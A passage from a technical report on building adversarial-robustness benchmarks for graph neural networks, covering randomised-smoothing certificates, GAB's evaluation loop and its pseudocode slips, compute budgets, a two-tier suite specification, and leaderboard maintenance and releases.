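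The results of some attacks also vary a great deal between repetitions. On AMiner, the undefended graph attention network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.75 points over ten repetitions of TDGIA, but only 0.06 points over ten of SPEIT. Average accuracy is the right score for an attacker who cannot query the model. It understates the threat from one who can, because that attacker could try several altered graphs and keep the one that changes the most predictions.

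### Certificates as lower bounds

All the scores so far come from attacks and bound the model's true robustness from above, whereas certificates bound it from below. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions provably survive every change within the budget. If $\mathrm{cert}(b)$ is certified accuracy and $\mathrm{rob}(b)$ is the unknown accuracy on the worst permitted graph, then

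$$\mathrm{cert}(b) \;\le\; \mathrm{rob}(b) \;\le\; e(b)$$

Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for almost any trained model. It makes many copies of the graph, deletes each link in each copy with probability $q$, runs the model on all the copies and takes the majority class. Suppose class A wins a share $p$ of the copies of the clean graph, and the attacker then adds $k$ links. In a share $q^k$ of the copies, the random deletion removes all $k$ of them, and what is left looks exactly like a random copy of the clean graph. Class A therefore keeps a share of at least

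$$q^k\, p$$

and if this is above one half, A still has the majority. With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.9$, the bound is 0.53 for five added links and 0.48 for six. The proof covers up to five new links anywhere in the graph, whichever attack chooses them. A similar argument covers links that the attacker deletes.

In practice, $p$ has to be estimated. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for A, the true share is above about 0.878 with 99% confidence, and that bound still covers five links.

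This method's proof applies to the majority vote, not to the original model. Deleting 90% of the links can also lower clean accuracy considerably. The method treats the trained model as fixed, so it covers evasion but not poisoning. Covering poisoning would need a vote among many models trained on different random copies.

A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy under any attack within a given budget, which attacks alone cannot provide. If model X has a certified accuracy of 52% and some attack reduces model Y's accuracy to 50%, then X is more robust than Y at that budget, and no future attack can change this. If Y's accuracy falls only to 58%, the comparison is unresolved. Certificates also help detect errors. If an attack reduces a model's accuracy below the certified level by more than the confidence level allows, either the proof or the code is wrong.

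A suite should report certified accuracy alongside the MLP's, for the same reason as the other scores. A model that ignores every link is certifiably robust on every prediction at any budget of link changes, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy.

Ngo and colleagues left certificates out of GAB because most defences lack certification code. That is a good reason not to compare certificates built for particular defences, but a weaker one for leaving out randomised smoothing, which needs only the model's predictions. On a graph the size of Cora, one run of a GCN classifies every node, so smoothing over a thousand randomly perturbed copies takes a thousand runs of a small model for the whole test set. A defence that preprocesses the graph would have to repeat that work for every copy, and a language model with billions of parameters would need a thousand runs for each node. For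 those defences, the benchmark could certify a sample of the target nodes.

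## Assembling, running and maintaining the suite

Once the designer has chosen the attackers, graphs, models, attacks and scores, someone has to write a program that runs the evaluations in a fixed order, pay for the computing time and keep the program working. GAB's evaluation loop is a good starting point, although it needs far more computation than one would expect from its published run count.

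### GAB's evaluation loop

For each graph and each victim model, Ngo and colleagues go through these steps:

1. **Split the data.** They draw five random splits, each with 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. All models use the same five.
2. **Select the settings.** On each split they train the model with every combination in its grid and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. The graph is still clean.
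3. **Retrain.** They train the selected model again. This step and all the later ones run three times per split.
4. **Choose targets.** They pick 50 test nodes that the retrained model classifies correctly.
5. **Attack.** The attack computes an altered graph for one target.
6. **Score evasion.** The trained model classifies the target on the altered graph.
7. **Retrain on the altered graph.** A new model with the same settings trains on the attacked data.
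8. **Score poisoning.** The new model classifies the target. The program then restores the original graph and moves to the next target.

Most of this is worth copying, but three runs on each of five splits is not the best use of 15 trained models. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of a result between splits and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between runs on the same split. With $K$ splits and $R$ runs per split, the variance of the average is

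$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{KR}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points between splits and 2 points between runs on the same split. Five splits with three runs each give a standard error of 1.9 points. Fifteen splits with one run each give 1.2 points, because extra runs on a split reduce only the error from variation between runs. However, each extra split needs its own tuning. For a GCN in GAB, ten more splits would take 21,870 more training runs.

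In GRB, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues repeat each attack ten times on one fixed split, so their standard deviations do not measure how much a result depends on which nodes were labelled.

### Two slips in the pseudocode

GAB's pseudocode records a 1 when the model classifies the target correctly after the attack and a 0 otherwise, then averages these values to get the success rate. The text instead defines success as a changed prediction. If an attack flips 15 of 50 targets, the success rate is 30% under the text's definition and 70% under the pseudocode's.

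GAB's published results follow its text rather than its pseudocode. For GNNGuard on Chameleon, where no attack changed a prediction, GAB reports a rate of 0.00, whereas the pseudocode's rule would have produced 100%.

The pseudocode for selecting settings contains another slip, passing the test nodes to the training function where the main loop passes the validation nodes. Training stops early when accuracy on the validation nodes stops improving, so code that follows this pseudocode would use the test nodes to decide when to stop. This is probably a typing error, because the text states that selection uses only training and validation nodes. But this time there is no simple way to check from the results, since such a leak would only make the models look slightly more accurate.

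A researcher who rebuilt the benchmark from the pseudocode alone would rank the attacks backwards and might leak test data. Published code removes the ambiguity because anyone can read how it computes the score. Ngo and colleagues have released theirs, with separate scripts for tuning and evaluation. Users can switch on or off tuned settings, the degree criterion for targets, evasion and poisoning, so they can repeat GAB's comparisons one choice at a time.

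Code can contain the same mistakes as pseudocode, so a suite should include tests with known answers:

- A model that ignores the links must have a misclassification rate of exactly 0 under every evasion attack on links.
- An attack that changes nothing must leave clean accuracy unchanged.
- On the small example from the first section, one link to the node scoring −3 must produce a misclassification rate of 100%.

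The third test would catch the reversed score immediately.

### What the loop costs

Ngo and colleagues report 453,461 training runs, 354,501 (78%) for tuning and 98,960 for evaluating attacks, but their breakdown adds up to 432,560. The tuning total counts the 14,151 combinations of settings as runs, and without them it is 340,350. The evaluation rows add up to 92,210.

A much larger discrepancy comes from the retraining. Each target has its own altered graph, so one poisoning result (one attack, one victim, one graph and one budget) needs

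$$5 \text{ splits} \times 3 \text{ runs} \times 50 \text{ targets} = 750$$

retrained models. Ngo and colleagues define an experiment as one training of a victim model but count only 15 per result, one for each split and run. The main tables hold about 2,000 poisoning results, which makes about 1.5 million retrainings if the code follows the pseudocode. Tuning would then account for about 19% of all training runs instead of 78%.

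Compute estimates based on the published count will be badly wrong for slow defences. RUNG, for example, takes about 131 seconds to train on Cora. Seven attacks at five budgets give 35 poisoning results, which would take 19 hours at 15 runs per result and 40 days at 750.

### Cheaper tuning and cheaper poisoning

The GCN's grid has seven settings with three values each, giving $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. One setting is the batch size. If the GCN trains on the whole graph at once, as is usual on small graphs, the batch size has no effect and each distinct model is trained three times.

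A random search is much cheaper. If a designer tries $n$ combinations drawn at random, the probability that at least one is among the best 5% of the grid is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 95% for $n = 60$. With at most 60 combinations per model and split, GAB's tuning would have taken 18,405 runs instead of 340,350, a saving of 95%. Random search also makes extra splits affordable, because ten more splits for a GCN would take 600 runs instead of 21,870.

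By GAB's count, this would remove about three quarters of all runs. With retrainings included, it would remove less than a fifth, so a designer also has to cut the number of retrained models. The simplest way is to run poisoning tests on fewer targets, graphs and budgets than evasion tests, which need no retraining. Attacking the whole test set at once also helps, because one altered graph affects all the test nodes and one retrained model is enough to evaluate them.

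### A specification in two tiers

The small tier below is for a researcher who wants to know whether one new defence improves on existing models. The full tier is for a team that publishes a ranking. Both tiers draw target nodes by degree before any training and use the same nodes for every model.

| | Small: one new defence | Full: benchmark release |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Cora, PubMed, Amazon-ratings | The same three, plus Roman-empire, Tolokers and ogbn-arxiv |
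| Evasion tests | Inductive, on all graphs | Inductive, on all graphs |
| Poisoning tests | Cora | Cora, PubMed, Amazon-ratings |
| Splits and seeds | Five splits, one trained model on each | Ten splits, one trained model on each; ten seeds on ogbn-arxiv's official split |
| Targets per split | 100, in four degree bands of 25 | 200 in four bands of 50 for evasion, 40 of them for poisoning; also the whole test set |
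| Models | The new defence, GCN, GraphSAGE, a GAT with adversarial training, an MLP | Four undefended models including a graph transformer, seven defences including a GAT with adversarial training, an MLP |
| Tuning | 60 random settings per model and split | The same; for evasion, also a second choice among the 60 by accuracy under attack |
| Attacks | Random changes, L¹D-RND, Nettack, PR-BCD on the victim itself, an attack designed against the defence, a brute-force search on Cora | All of these, plus SGA, EvA, an injection attack, a feature attack and a meta-gradient attack; transfer attacks computed on four architectures |
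| Budgets per target | One and five changes; 100% of the target's degree | One, two and five changes; 25%, 50% and 100% of the degree |
| Limits per result | 24 hours, 24 GB of GPU memory | 24 hours, 48 GB of GPU memory |
| Scores | Clean accuracy; share of targets still classified correctly under the strongest attack, per band and budget | The same, plus accuracy curves and relative area for whole test sets, certified accuracy and paired differences |

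Choosing settings by accuracy under attack needs no extra training, because it tests the same 60 models on validation nodes whose links an attack has changed. The adversarially trained GAT is included only in the evasion tests, because its training assumes a clean graph. Poisoning tests reuse the settings chosen for the evasion tests. They use one attack at one budget in the small tier and three attacks at three budgets in the full tier.

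| Training runs | Small | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 5 models × 3 graphs × 5 splits × 60 = 4,500 | 12 models × 5 graphs × 10 splits × 60, plus 720 on ogbn-arxiv = 36,720 |
| Final victim models | 75 | 720 |
| Surrogates | 15 | 240 |
| Retraining after attacks on single nodes | 3 models × 5 splits × 100 targets = 1,500 | 10 models × 3 graphs × 10 splits × 40 targets × 9 = 108,000 |
| Retraining after attacks on whole test sets | None | 10 models × 3 graphs × 10 splits × 3 budgets × 3 seeds = 2,700 |
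| Control runs on the clean graph | 150 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,240 | 151,380 |

At an average of 5 seconds per run, training for the small tier takes about 9 hours on one GPU. The brute-force search chooses each change by testing every possible link change at the target and its neighbours, which takes about 21,700 predictions if the average target has seven neighbours. Choosing two changes for each of 500 targets, on both the new defence and the GCN, takes about 43 million predictions, or another 12 hours at a thousandth of a second each.

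The full tier needs about a twelfth of the training runs that GAB's loop implies. At an average of 30 seconds per run, it takes 53 days on one GPU, or about a week on eight. These figures exclude the time to run the attacks, and a meta-gradient attack trains many models internally. They also exclude the time people need to design an attack against each defence.

The small tier can detect only large differences. Its five splits provide 125 targets per degree band, so a misclassification rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, even if no node appears twice. The full tier provides 500 targets per band for evasion (a standard error of 2.2 points) but only 100 for poisoning (5 points). Researchers should report a three-point lead on the small tier as a tie.

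A designer can build much of this on existing code. GAB's code already loads 26 graphs, in addition to the large public collection that includes ogbn-arxiv. The 26 include three versions of Cora, two of CiteSeer, and Roman-empire, Amazon-ratings and Tolokers, although GAB's published results do not use the last three.

### What the existing benchmarks provide

None of the four main robustness studies meets every requirement. The last column below covers the text-graph benchmark that Lei and colleagues published in October 2025.

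| Requirement | GRB (2021) | The 2022 study | GAB (2026) | Text-graph benchmark (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion and poisoning | Evasion only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evasion on nodes unseen in training | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Single nodes and whole test sets | Whole test sets only | Yes | Single nodes only | Whole test sets only |
| At least five random splits | No, one split with ten repeats | Yes | Yes, except on ogbn-arxiv | No, three |
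| Several budgets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, smaller ones in an appendix |
| Attacks adapted to the defences | No | Yes, for all seven | One attack, on two defences | Some, in an appendix |
| Attacks on features or text against defended models | Yes, features of new nodes | Preliminary test only | No | Yes |
| Published material | Code, graphs, trained models, attacked graphs | Code, attacked graphs | Code, splits, tuned settings | Code |
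| Leaderboard open to submissions | Yes | No | No | No |

The 2022 study has the best attacks, GRB has the best system for releasing and comparing results, and GAB has the most thorough tuning. Lei and colleagues compared their design with four earlier robustness evaluations, of which only GRB tested evasion on unseen nodes. The other three, which cover language models on graphs, let defenders memorise the clean graph.

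### GRB's leaderboard and its upkeep

GRB has separate modules for loading a graph, training a model and running an attack. An attack takes a trained model and a graph and returns the altered graph, so the same attack code can run on a surrogate or on the victim itself, and new attacks can be added without changing the rest of the program. Zheng and colleagues also provide a single command that recomputes the leaderboard for a chosen graph.

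To add a method to GRB, a researcher fills in an online form, and the team promises to check the result within a week. That is realistic because GRB's leaderboard tests attacks after training, so models need no retraining for each target. Adding one defence to the full tier above would take about 14,500 training runs, or five days on one GPU at 30 seconds each. A defence as slow as RUNG would take much longer, so the submission rules should include a time limit for training.

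The suite needs people to maintain it. According to a software index's check in December 2024, the code of Zheng and colleagues was last changed on 6 November 2023 and had seven open issues. The newest announcement in the project's description is from November 2021, and the version it offers for installation is still 0.1.0. The code requires exact versions of libraries from 2020 and 2021, including PyTorch 1.8.0. Fixed versions help researchers reproduce the original numbers, but they become harder to install every year. GAB will have the same problem, because its experiments used Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in October 2024.

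The attacks GRB ranks also date from 2021 or earlier, while PR-BCD, EvA and the adaptive attacks of 2022 came out around the same time or later. A defence at the top of that leaderboard has withstood attacks from 2021 or earlier, but its rank is weak evidence of how it would perform against newer ones.

A benchmark team can make neglect less likely, and easier to notice:

- Publish a container, a file that holds the operating system, the libraries and the code together, so that the suite still runs when the libraries are out of date.
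- Run the small tier automatically every month on a GCN and one defence, and publish the date of the last successful run beside the leaderboard.
- Name the people responsible and the date until which they have funding. After that date, the site should label the leaderboard as an archive.

### Versions of the scores

Adding a stronger attack changes the scores of models that have not changed. Suppose defence X has a combined misclassification rate of 25% and defence Y has 28%. A new attack raises them to 45% and 30%, so Y now has the lower rate. A paper that called X the best defence was right for the old set of attacks, but its readers need to know which set it used.

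Three-part version numbers solve this. In version 2.4.1, for example, the first number changes when the graphs, splits or targets change, the second when the team adds an attack, and the third when it fixes a mistake. Scores are comparable only if the first two numbers agree. The old tables stay online, and every paper cites the version it used. GAB's repository has no numbered releases, so researchers who build on it should cite the exact commit they used.

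A new attack can never lower the combined rate, so the rate helps to catch errors in an update. If a model's combined rate falls between versions 2.3 and 2.4, something other than the new attack must have changed.

The combined rate also reduces the compute needed for updates, because the team needs to run a new attack only on the targets that have survived all the others. In the full tier, a new poisoning attack on single nodes takes 36,000 retrainings if it covers every target. If the older attacks have already flipped 40% of the targets, it takes 21,600. The team then doesn't learn the new attack's own success rate, which its developers will want to know, but they can measure it themselves with the small tier.

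New attacks also make it unfair to compare older defences with recent ones. A defence from 2022 may have faced four years of attempts to break it, while one submitted last week has faced only its developers' own attack. The leaderboard should show how many attacks researchers have designed against each defence and the date of the latest one, so that readers can tell when a top-ranked defence is largely untested because no outsiders have tried to break it.

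### What to release

GRB's downloads include its graphs, the weights of its trained models and the altered graphs from its attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise link their code from a public project page. A new suite should publish at least the following:

| Material | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Graph files, splits and target lists | Test a new model on exactly the same nodes |
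| Every setting tried during tuning, with its validation accuracy | Check whether each model had a fair search |
| Weights of the final victim models | Run a new evasion attack without training anything |
| Altered graphs | Test a new defence without running the attacks |
| The prediction for every target after every attack | Compare two models node by node, or recalculate any score |
| Attack code and settings | Adapt an attack to a new defence |
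| Scoring code and its tests | Find mistakes such as a reversed success rate |

Storage is hardly an obstacle. A two-layer GCN with 64 hidden units on Cora has about 92,000 weights, which take up 0.4 MB. Altered graphs take even less space if the team stores only the changed links. Each link is two 4-byte node numbers, so five changed links for each of 2,000 targets on ogbn-arxiv take 80 KB. Storing every link of the graph for each target in the same format would take about 19 GB.

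The retrained models from the poisoning tests are the one exception. The full tier produces more than 100,000 of them, and others can check the scores from the predictions and random seeds alone. Anyone who doubts a result can retrain that model on the altered graph.
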